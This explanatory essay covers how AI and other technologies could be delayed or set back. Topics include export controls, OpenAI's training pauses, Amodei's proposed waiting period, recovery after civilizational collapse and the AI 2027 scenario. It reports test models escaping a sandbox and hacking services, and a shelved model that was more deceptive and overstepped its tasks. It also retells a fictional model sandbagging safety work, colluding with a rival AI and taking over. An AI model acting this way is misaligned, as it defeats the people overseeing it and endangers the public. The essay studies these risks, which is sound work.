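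None of these figures measures the effect of the controls, which depends on how far behind Chinese companies would have been without them. A three-month lag would mean the controls added two months if the companies would otherwise have been one month behind, but nothing if they would have been three months behind anyway.

A model can trail the leaders for reasons unrelated to export controls. Raschka finds that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi, although Amazon can buy all the chips it can afford. A company may have started late, or it may keep its best work private. Chinese companies may also have closed models that are better than the ones they give away.

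Following is also easier than leading, because a follower can read the leaders' published research, skip experiments that failed elsewhere and train its model on the answers of a stronger one. A company can therefore be only a short way behind and still have a serious shortage of chips. The shortage may mainly limit how many experiments the company can run and how many copies of a model it can offer to customers, and benchmarks don't measure either. If AI does more and more of the research, the number of copies will matter more, and the controls could have a larger effect later than they have so far.

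The measurements also have problems. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using a single set of benchmarks to compare models over several years, because each benchmark suits the period in which it was designed. Raschka's figure changes daily. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days passed without a successor. Finally, a lag in months doesn't show changes in pace. If the leaders progress twice as fast as before, a follower three months behind has to make up what used to be six months of progress.

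AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it had been through most of 2025, even though most computing power was going to the United States. The export controls may still have kept the gap from narrowing further. A better test would compare Chinese companies' training runs before and after each change in the rules, but the companies publish few of the necessary details. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI somewhat, while giving China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would slow AI in both countries.

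### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI defines these as the ability to devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

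OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and tests continued after that, but the largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI published the post on 18 August. During the pause, the company made its research systems harder to break out of and extended monitoring to more of its training.

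The monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. It adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If it covered everything and the budget stayed the same, the company would have a sixth less computing power for research. Under Gan's assumption that quadrupling computing power doubles research speed, research would be about 9 percent slower, a loss of about a month every year. The actual slowdown is continual but smaller, because the monitoring covers only part of the work.

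OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that frontier training now runs without live internet access. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release.

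At the end of September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

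Going by release dates, the public waited about a month longer for a new model. But shelving GPT-6.1 may have delayed development by much less, because OpenAI may have already begun work on the successor. And if a company uses an unreleased model in its own research, withholding that model from customers does little to slow development of the next one.

The pauses did not visibly slow the field either. On 23 October, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A few weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record. Anthropic had said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

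### What a few weeks amount to

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. In November, he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

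One way to judge these delays is by the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR tracks the length at which models succeed about half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length doubled roughly every 3.5 months among models released in 2025, though it covers only coding tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits a slower doubling of 5.5 months to METR's data on closed models. At those rates, a complete stop would forgo the following growth:

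| Delay | Length | Growth at 5.5-month doubling | Growth at 3.5-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 5% | 7% |
| OpenAI's August pause | 14 days | 6% | 10% |
| Amodei's wait, lower end | 60 days | 28% | 48% |
| Amodei's wait, upper end | 90 days | 45% | 80% |

OpenAI's pauses were partial, so they set the company back less than the table shows. A company can also make up some of the loss afterwards, because it accumulates chips and untested ideas during a pause.

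Amodei's wait would have a larger effect because it would recur. Suppose a company working at twice its old pace needs six months to build each major model. If it stops for 60 to 90 days each time, its average pace falls to 1.3 to 1.5 times the old one. If it needs only three months per model, a 90-day stop returns it to its old pace. These are upper limits on the slowdown, since the proposal would let researchers keep working with older models during the wait.

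The wait is sensibly timed, because it would come when people can test the new model but before that model can influence its successor. Whether 60 to 90 days is enough depends on how quickly tests reveal problems. McAleese guessed that a year of safety research lowers the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point. If that is right, each 90-day wait would lower it by only about a quarter of a point. A day spent testing a finished model might lower the risk much more than an average day of research, but nobody has measured this either.

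American companies that waited ninety days while Chinese ones continued could also lose much of their lead. Kimi is almost exactly ninety days behind the best public models on general benchmarks and about twice that in cybersecurity, although these comparisons leave out American companies' unreleased models. A law would at least remove the fear of losing to another American company.

### Encryption: a defence that came first

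In early December 2026 the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, encryption and signature methods designed to resist quantum computers.

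Fortunately, new encryption standards were ready when AI found weaknesses in older methods. The mathematician Peter Shor had shown in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break the most common kinds of public-key encryption. To guard against this, the US standards agency, NIST, asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and published its first finished standards in August 2024.

If AI had discovered the same weaknesses six years earlier, in 2020, banks and governments would have had several candidate replacements but no standard, and choosing one in a hurry would have been risky. In 2022, researchers used ordinary computers to break two of the candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, which other experts had tried to break for years. Banks and governments might therefore have moved from one weak system to another.

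A standard is much less useful until it is installed. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027, and on 2 December the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up theirs. The government's earlier plan had given its agencies until 2035. The discovery therefore endangered one protective technology and sped up the adoption of its replacement.

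The outcome depends on who finds the weaknesses next. Two companies found them independently, so a third may find them before most of the internet has switched. Withholding the methods gains some time, perhaps several months if other developers' unreleased models are as far behind as their public ones. Switching also can't protect messages that someone has already copied and stored. The new standards have had less scrutiny than the old ones, so stronger models may find weaknesses in them too.

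### Who should set the pace

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not propose a particular pace. It reflected the worry that governments could not slow AI down even if they decided to, because they cannot reliably check what companies in other countries are doing. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk later backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

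Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 but not enacted, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, a ban that lasts until someone does is easier to defend than a 90-day wait. One objection is that other countries might go ahead. Another is that the law has to define which systems it covers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would cover models people already use. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This would also be hard to define, because METR's findings imply that AI already does a good deal of this work, and the law would have to set a limit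 on how much is allowed.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The charge is somewhat persuasive, because risk assessments and outside evaluators take a smaller share of a large company's budget than of a small one's, and a rule that stops everyone from advancing helps whoever is ahead. But Amodei's waiting period would apply to much stronger models, so it would restrict the leading companies first and give others time to catch up. A rule can benefit both a company and the public, so we can't judge from Amodei's motives whether the plan would reduce risk.

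In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative. But they argue that people and organizations change slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They would rather reform institutions and make society more resilient than rely on controlling the models. If they are right, a delay of a few weeks in training matters little to society compared with the years that organizations take to adapt.

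This argument is convincing for hospitals, schools and most businesses, which have to reorganize their work before they gain much from AI, but less so for dangers that don't depend on organizations adopting it. OpenAI's models hacked other companies during a test, before any customer had adopted them.

Slow institutions can also add to the danger. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study fixes to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, and the model found ways to attack six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Slowing the release of such models would give defenders more time. Delivering fixes faster would do the same without requiring any agreement among rival AI companies, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan recommend this kind of resilience.

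## Collapse and recovery: technology set back by decades or centuries

A collapse of civilization could delay almost every technology at once, for decades, for centuries or for good, whereas OpenAI's pauses lasted days. Shovelain and Turchin describe such a collapse as a "smaller global catastrophe" that stops technological progress without causing extinction. In their model, the effect is the same whether or not civilization ever rebuilds, because dangerous tools stop spreading either way. But a collapse without recovery is itself an existential catastrophe, so total risk depends greatly on whether civilization recovers.

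Watson, in *The Technological Wavefront*, uses "W-risk", short for wavefront or whimper risk, to mean the danger of a collapse with no recovery. Despite the name, Bostrom's scheme would class this as a crunch rather than a whimper. A society can keep growing more complex as long as it meets each new need for resources in time. If it fails, it falls back to a simpler level. Watson argues that ours could not recover, because we have already used the cheap energy that a second attempt would need, and because nobody knows how to make a car or a computer chip from start to finish. The trigger could be a financial crash, or a solar storm like the one in 1859, which sent so much current through telegraph lines that they worked without power. Watson considers W-risk much more likely than extinction but gives no estimate.

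### Four trajectories

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) sort civilization's possible futures into four kinds. In a status quo trajectory, civilization stays roughly as it is. In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more disasters greatly harm it. In a technological transformation, inventions such as advanced AI put it on a fundamentally different course, for better or worse. In an astronomical trajectory, it spreads beyond Earth. The researchers doubt the status quo can last, since the Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable and something else will probably change civilization long before that.

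Baum and colleagues divide catastrophes by what the survivors lose. Survivors might keep farming but lose industry, or they might lose both and live by hunting and gathering. Baum and colleagues think it quite likely that farming would survive a catastrophe or eventually be redeveloped. They are much less confident about industry. They tentatively give it only a small chance of surviving and, if it is lost, about equal chances of recovery and permanent loss.

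On their account, a collapse can do lasting harm even if civilization fully recovers. If civilization would grow until some fixed date, such as when expanding space puts distant galaxies out of reach, a delay leaves it smaller in the end. The delay does no long-run harm only if growth would have stopped at a fixed size anyway.

### What survivors would need

Recovery requires enough people living close enough together to have children. Estimates of the smallest human population that could last for many generations range from 150 to 40,000, though bands of perhaps 70 people may have settled the Americas and Polynesia. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Rodriguez (2020) thinks extinction within a generation would be exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died, very unlikely if 90 percent died and the climate cooled sharply, and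 fairly unlikely if 99.99 percent died, leaving 800,000 people. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

Much of Rodriguez's confidence comes from how scattered the survivors would be. Suppose eight million people live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. She acknowledges that this is too low if the same things threaten many groups. A 1 percent chance of something that would kill every group, such as a pathogen that persists in animals, would raise the total risk to at least 1 percent, about thirty times as high.

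At first, survivors could live on food from shops and warehouses. Rodriguez expects this "grace period", a term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*, to last one to ten years. One to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, and she expects at least a tenth of them to be able to keep feeding themselves. City dwellers would have to learn to feed themselves, and some precedents are discouraging. The more than 100 explorers of the Franklin expedition were well supplied but slowly died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did.

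Dartnell's book explains how to restart farming with simple materials. According to the summary in Rodriguez's draft on technological stagnation, survivors could get potassium from wood ash, nitrogen from manure and phosphorus from crushed bones. With crop rotation and fairly simple machines, each farm worker could feed five other people, freeing them to do other work. Baum and colleagues add that traditional crop varieties are far more productive than the plants early farmers started with, although some modern varieties would do badly without the herbicides they were designed for.

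The climate may matter more than fertilizer. People have had roughly their present mental abilities for 250,000 to 300,000 years. That period included three warm intervals between ice ages, but people developed farming only in the latest and most stable one. Greenhouse gases should postpone the next ice age by at least tens of thousands of years, but they could also make the world too hot for easy farming. This is the main reason Rodriguez has become more pessimistic since she wrote the draft. The philosopher William MacAskill is less worried about heat. He argues in *What We Owe the Future* (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, 2022) that temperate regions would suffer less, that rich countries could adapt and that frozen land further north would become available. But he is asking whether warming could bring down a working civilization, and survivors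 of a collapse would not have a rich country's means of adapting.

Much written knowledge would probably survive. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. Around 80,000 are in countries that a nuclear war would probably spare and that have very dry regions, where books can last for centuries. After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked his chief librarian about microfilming the most important books and burying copies around the country. The librarian drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes. They dropped the plan, partly because it might cause panic and partly because libraries in university towns would probably survive anyway.

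However, books are a poor substitute for practice. Islanders in Vanuatu once forgot how to build seaworthy canoes, and builders lost the Roman method of making concrete for well over a thousand years even though the Pantheon was still standing. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher and a small group may have nobody who ends up better. Watson therefore wants printed manuals from several decades, so that survivors could start from whatever level of technology they had fallen to.

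Watson's claim about fuel is too strong. Rodriguez points out that one open-pit mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. Survivors could dig such coal without advanced equipment, and they could also use charcoal and water power. But the Wyoming coal would be useless to survivors in India or Brazil until they had long-distance transport. Baum and colleagues expect later civilizations to be smaller than ours, mainly because of the missing fossil fuels. The supply also shrinks as mining continues. Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on MacAskill's chapter about collapse, gives this as an extra reason to close coal plants quickly.

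Metals should be easier to find than fuel, because people have already mined and refined them and left them in cities and landfills. Working them takes skill but not much equipment. In the 1980s a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. During the Bosnian War, people made floating generators out of car alternators. Some salvaged parts would save generations of work. The first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but a survivor who finds one could use it to make more.

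It is much harder to say whether survivors would have the institutions that industry needs. The industrial revolution began only once, in Britain, and then spread. Some economic historians emphasize Britain's high wages and cheap energy, others its scientific culture and institutions. China under the Song dynasty had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery, but its growth stalled in the thirteenth century. This may mean that industry needs a rare combination of conditions, or that China was unlucky. We can infer little from the lack of a second independent industrial revolution, because British methods spread before anyone else had much time to invent their own.

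### How long recovery might take

Rodriguez's draft puts numbers on all this. She wrote it in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She starts with the time industry would take to appear after farming if history ran again. Her best guess is 10,000 years. If Britain was so lucky that only a tenth of such histories would have industrialized as early as ours did, the average rises to 90,000 years. She then estimates how much faster or slower survivors would progress because of what the old civilization had left them:

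| What the survivors inherit | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Useful materials, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Better health and faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by the combined range gives 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years by it gives 1,000 to 33,000 years. Most of the speedup comes from institutions, which she calls the most uncertain factor. Without that factor, survivors would progress between about half as fast and nine times as fast as the first time, and her best guess would become 1,100 to 18,000 years.

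She goes on to estimate that humanity has a 97 to 99.99 percent chance of recovering before a natural disaster wipes it out. This amounts to a race. If recovery takes R years on average and the yearly chance of natural extinction is 1 in 870,000, a limit based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, then

Chance of recovering first ≈ 870,000 / (870,000 + R)

With R at 33,000 this is about 96 percent, close to the bottom of her range. The record of our own species alone allows an annual risk of natural extinction as high as 1 in 14,000, which would lower the chance to about 30 percent. Both figures assume that recovery stays possible for as long as people survive. Baum and colleagues doubt this, because survivors might lack fuel or have only a few thousand suitable years between ice ages.

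Jehn (2024) estimates recovery time from the historical record instead of multipliers. Going from hunting and gathering to established farming took about 2,000 years where conditions were good. Going from there to a complex society on the verge of industry took about 2,500 years, judging by data on 23 regions. Industrialization took roughly another 500. The total is 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn thinks a return to preindustrial complexity is likely once people are farming, but is unsure about industrialization. These estimates may be too long because they take little account of what survivors could learn from books and ruins.

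Other estimates are far shorter. According to an abstract of the work, Ladish (2020) expects full recovery within a few decades to a couple of hundred years and thinks states would have to lead it. Much of the disagreement is about how far civilization falls. Recovery would be faster in a country that still has a government, engineers and a few power stations to repair than among the descendants of hunter-gatherers, who would have to reinvent the technology.

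### Evidence from past disasters

The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and perhaps a tenth of the world's population. Europe's population took about two centuries to recover, but the plague did little harm to the continent's technological development. In Hiroshima, the atomic bomb killed around 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90 percent of the buildings, but the city regained its former population in about a decade. Within days of the bombing, a bank had reopened and some trains were running. Cologne had lost around 95 percent of its inhabitants by the end of the Second World War, mostly through evacuation, but was back to its prewar population by 1959.

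The city of Rome is a much less encouraging case. It was the first city to exceed a million inhabitants, and after its decline in the fifth century it took about 1,400 years to surpass its old peak. Recovery took this long even though people still lived in the surrounding region and other parts of the world kept developing.

Longer records show that recovery is common but slow. Jehn describes a study by Riris and colleagues (2024) that used radiocarbon dates to estimate how populations rose and fell over the last 30,000 years. Most declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took 2,000. Societies that had suffered more setbacks recovered faster, so modern civilization, which has had few, may recover more slowly.

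None of this is strong evidence about a worldwide collapse. Hiroshima could get food, steel and trained people from the rest of Japan, and Japan could trade with countries that had not been bombed. Cologne had similar help, and most of its missing inhabitants were alive and could come home. The Black Death left buildings, tools and farmland intact. China cut the share of its workforce in agriculture from about 80 to 25 percent in only 50 years, but it used technology that other countries already had. Jehn therefore thinks survivors of a global collapse would need roughly the original 500 years to make the same shift.

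Past societies were also less dependent on distant suppliers. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that most disasters would leave some habitable refuge, such as Australia after a volcanic winter. He worries more about power and food systems failing one after another, which would leave people less able to withstand the next shock. History shows that people are hard to wipe out and that damaged cities recover well when the world around them is working, but it includes no example of an industrial civilization restarting without help.

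### Which technologies would come first

Survivors who had books would redevelop technology in a different order from the first time. They would know about germs, so soap, clean water and rehydration salts could arrive centuries before heavy industry. Generating electricity takes little more than magnets, wire and a water wheel, and prisoners of war in the 1940s built radios using razor blades and pencil leads. A society could therefore have radio and electric light while still moving goods by horse and sail. Cheap steel and cement would come late because they need so much heat, and computer chips would come later still.

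A recovering state might rebuild nuclear weapons long before it could build the satellites and sensors that help rivals check each other's arsenals and avoid false alarms. In the 1940s, most of the cost of the atomic bomb went into producing uranium-235 and plutonium. Both last for thousands of years or more, so survivors who found old warheads would already have the hardest part to make, even after the weapons had stopped working. They would also know that a bomb was possible, as the Soviet Union did after Hiroshima.

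Engineered pathogens and advanced AI would probably return later than nuclear weapons, since both depend on precise manufacturing and large supply chains. The gap could be longer or shorter than it was the first time, because scarce fuel would slow the rebuilding of industry, while old textbooks would save researchers much trial and error.

People today can influence this order a little by choosing what to preserve. A vault of medical and farming manuals is a form of differential technological development, since it helps survivors regain protective knowledge first. Watson also proposes preserving designs for thorium reactors that a society with the industry of the First World War could build. This is riskier because, although such reactors would ease the fuel shortage, they also produce uranium-233, which can be used in weapons.

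### More time or more danger

Some people may find consolation in the time a collapse would give humanity to grow wiser before it faced the most dangerous technologies. Far fewer people could engineer a pathogen afterwards, and survivors would remember the collapse as a reason to be careful. Waiting without advanced technology would not be very risky in itself. Toby Ord estimates natural existential risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, which adds up to about half a percent over 5,000 years. Small, scattered populations would be more vulnerable than this suggests, but the risk would have to be many times higher to outweigh any benefit from the delay on its own.

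Any wisdom gained from the disaster would have to last until the dangerous technologies returned. After thirty years, most institutions would still be in place and many witnesses alive, but after a thousand years the disaster might be a legend. Survivors might reject technology altogether, but Rodriguez doubts that this would last, because every group would have to refuse its benefits for centuries and nobody without advanced technology could enforce such a rule worldwide. If the rejection failed, the world would face its old dangers again.

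A recovered civilization could also collapse again. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining enough technology for a civilization to cause its own collapse again, and the discussion of it stresses that each attempt uses up resources. Suppose each recovered civilization has a 50 percent chance of reaching lasting safety and otherwise collapses. If survivors always have a 90 percent chance of recovering, their overall chance of reaching safety is 82 percent. If their chance of recovering falls with each collapse, from 90 to 60 to 30 percent and then to zero, their overall chance is 61 percent.

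Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on collapse and recovery, considers both extinction and permanent collapse unlikely. In a comment on A Happier World's video, he says the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, because they might be much worse than today's. Hunger and violent competition could favour ruthless groups. A reader of Rodriguez's draft fears that the people most inclined to read books and rebuild would be among the first to die. A recovered world could improve on present values, but there is no obvious reason to expect a collapse to make that more likely.

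This affects how bad a collapse is compared with extinction. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, proposes dividing the expected long-term loss from a collapse by the loss from extinction. If q is the chance of recovery, and v is the expected value of a recovered civilization's future relative to ours, the ratio is

w = 1 − q × v

If civilization has a 97 percent chance of recovering from a collapse, and its future would then be as good as it would have been without the collapse, the collapse is 3 percent as bad as extinction. If the recovered civilization's future is worth only 70 percent as much, the figure rises to 32 percent. Baum notes that Bostrom and Ord argued only briefly that recovery is very likely, while the more detailed analysis by Baum and colleagues was less optimistic. Even someone who accepts the optimistic view of recovery should worry about how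 good the future would be afterwards, which nobody has seriously estimated.

### Why nobody should cause a setback on purpose

Shovelain and Turchin propose a worldwide control system that would license a limited number of groups to use dangerous technology and check that they follow safety rules. They do not conclude that it would be right to cause a smaller catastrophe, even if it might prevent a larger one.

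A deliberate collapse would kill an enormous number of people who had not agreed to it, for the sake of a benefit that rests on guesses about events centuries later. Most ethical views rule that out without any calculation. Even for someone who cared only about humanity's long-term survival, the estimated benefits of a collapse do not outweigh its risks.

Ord estimates a one in six existential risk over the next century. If that were all the danger ahead, a civilization that did not collapse would have an 83 percent chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. After a collapse with a 90 percent chance of recovery, the new civilization would have to reduce its own risk to about 7 percent to match those odds. If recovery were only as likely as permanent loss, which is roughly how Baum and colleagues sketch the prospects for industry, even eliminating all later risk would not make up the difference.

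Nobody could control the size of the disaster either. One severe enough to stop research in every country might kill far more people than intended or make recovery impossible. A more limited attack would leave some countries able to continue, and they would probably respond as governments did in the Second World War, by spending heavily on new weapons. Anyone attempting this would also need something like a nuclear arsenal or an engineered pandemic, and building one would create the danger that the setback was supposed to postpone.

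## How these events enter scenarios of later catastrophe

A scenario describes one sequence of events that could happen, whether or not it is likely. A timing event can be the first cause in that sequence, or a branch point where a decision about pace determines which of two very different endings follows. It can also change only the hazard rate of later stages, in which case it works like one of Ord's risk factors.

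### A collapse that interrupts geoengineering

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes a scenario triggered by a collapse of society. Before the collapse, people spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to counter global warming. This cools the ground quickly and might cost only several billion dollars a year, compared with a total of several trillion for mirrors in space. But the particles fall out of the stratosphere within about five years, so people have to keep replacing them. Greenhouse gases continue to build up, and the spraying offsets the warming they would otherwise cause.

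A pandemic, a nuclear war or some other disaster then destroys society's ability to keep spraying the particles. Temperatures climb towards the level they would have reached without them, by about 2°C per decade in computer simulations, ten times the rate of warming when the paper came out. The survivors have run out of fuel and fertilizer and are already farming by hand. They could get through an occasional heat wave by storing food from good years, but steady rapid warming would be harder. The best crop for each region might change every few years, and without climate science or long-distance trade, farmers wouldn't know which one to plant or be able to get the seed.

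Baum and colleagues can't rule out human extinction, though they call this part of their discussion exploratory. The survivors might also adapt and rebuild.

The scenario assumes that emissions stay high after the spraying starts, since otherwise there would be little hidden warming to return. Some economists expect emissions to fall instead, because fear of a rebound might push governments to cut them. The scenario also requires an enormous collapse if many countries are able to spray, because others can take over when one stops. Baum and colleagues judge that even the Second World War would not have been a large enough disaster. If a single country or a rich individual does all the spraying, a much smaller disaster could end it, but the rest of the world could then resume the spraying and phase it out slowly.

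So the collapse must fall within a fairly narrow range, severe enough to stop anyone from spraying for years but mild enough to leave survivors whom the warming can harm. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* notes that researchers still disagree about how serious a rebound would be and how well people could manage it.

Baum and colleagues also compare the total risk with and without spraying. If successful spraying removes the climate risk, and only a collapse would interrupt it, their comparison reduces to one condition. Spraying lowers the chance of permanently losing advanced civilization if

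P(R) × L(R) > P(C) × [L(D) − L(C)]

P(R) is the chance of ordinary climate change with no collapse, and P(C) is the chance of a collapse large enough to stop the spraying. L is the chance of permanent loss, defined separately for ordinary climate change (R), a collapse alone (C) and the double catastrophe (D).

Suppose L(R) is 1 in 1,000, Ord's estimate for climate change, and P(C) is 5 percent. Spraying then raises the total risk if the rebound adds more than about 2 percentage points to the chance that the survivors never recover. If P(C) is only 0.5 percent, the rebound must add more than about 20 points. The decision therefore depends heavily on the probability of disasters unrelated to the climate.

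Baum and colleagues suggest spreading the ability to spray across many regions, and using fewer particles so that any rebound is smaller. They also consider giving up all research on spraying, so that later governments are not tempted to use it. Such a moratorium would itself be a timing event. But a desperate government might start spraying anyway, without knowing how fast a rebound would be, so spreading the ability to spray seems the better precaution.

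### A vote on whether to slow down

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several other forecasters published in April 2025, the timing event is a decision about whether to slow down. By September 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human. About 300,000 copies of it make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. Then the company's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. For example, Agent-4 does better on some safety research when the team adds random noise to the model, which suggests it had been doing that work badly on purpose. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. After someone leaks the team's memo, a committee of company and government officials has to make the decision.

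In the ending where OpenBrain races on, Agent-4's successor serves Agent-4's goals instead of human ones. It gains the trust of the public and the army and reaches a secret agreement with its Chinese counterpart. In mid-2030, an AI the two designed together kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, catches them telling contradictory lies and shuts them down. It then builds a less capable model whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, and the government restores it by shutting down five American competitors and selling OpenBrain most of their computing power. China considers going to war. The two countries eventually agree on a treaty, and humans stay in control, although a small committee controls the AI.

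Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending, where humanity goes extinct, and about four months later, in April 2028, in the slowdown ending, where it survives. McAleese guesses that each year of safety research reduces risk by one percentage point, so four months would reduce it by about a third of a point. The scenario assumes the delay reduces risk far more, partly because researchers have a dangerous model to study and bring in dozens of outside experts. The slowdown also changes the order of development, because people get a model they can understand before more opaque ones arrive.

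However, comparing the two endings is not a fair test of slowing down. Kokotajlo and his co-authors based the race ending on what seemed most plausible, but they based the slowdown ending on what would most likely leave humans in control, so it had to succeed. They think slowing down is the better choice, but they don't endorse everything that follows in the story. One could write another ending in which OpenBrain slows down and DeepCent's model, also untrustworthy, takes over first.

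The choice also depends on how close the competitors are. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the same forecasters, gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each one month behind. A company in that position could lose its lead by pausing for a few weeks, even if China did nothing.

### Revised dates

The timeline in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing the scenario, according to AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Lifland, a co-author, expected the scenario's first big milestone, an AI that can do the work of the best human programmers, in 2030 instead of 2027.

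At first the group moved its forecasts to later dates. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75 percent.

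The forecasts then moved earlier again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest change followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4 percent.

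All of them now think an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. They also call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

The group's dates have moved by years in both directions within ten months, and the last change relied mainly on a single report whose best evidence is secret. But a company could face the choice between slowing down and racing in either 2027 or 2032 with the same arguments on each side, though perhaps with different rivals.

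### A war over Taiwan

In both endings of *AI 2027*, China has reason to attack Taiwan because the island makes most of America's AI chips. A real war or blockade could change the probability of several later steps in such a scenario at once, even without starting a catastrophe or determining how one ends.

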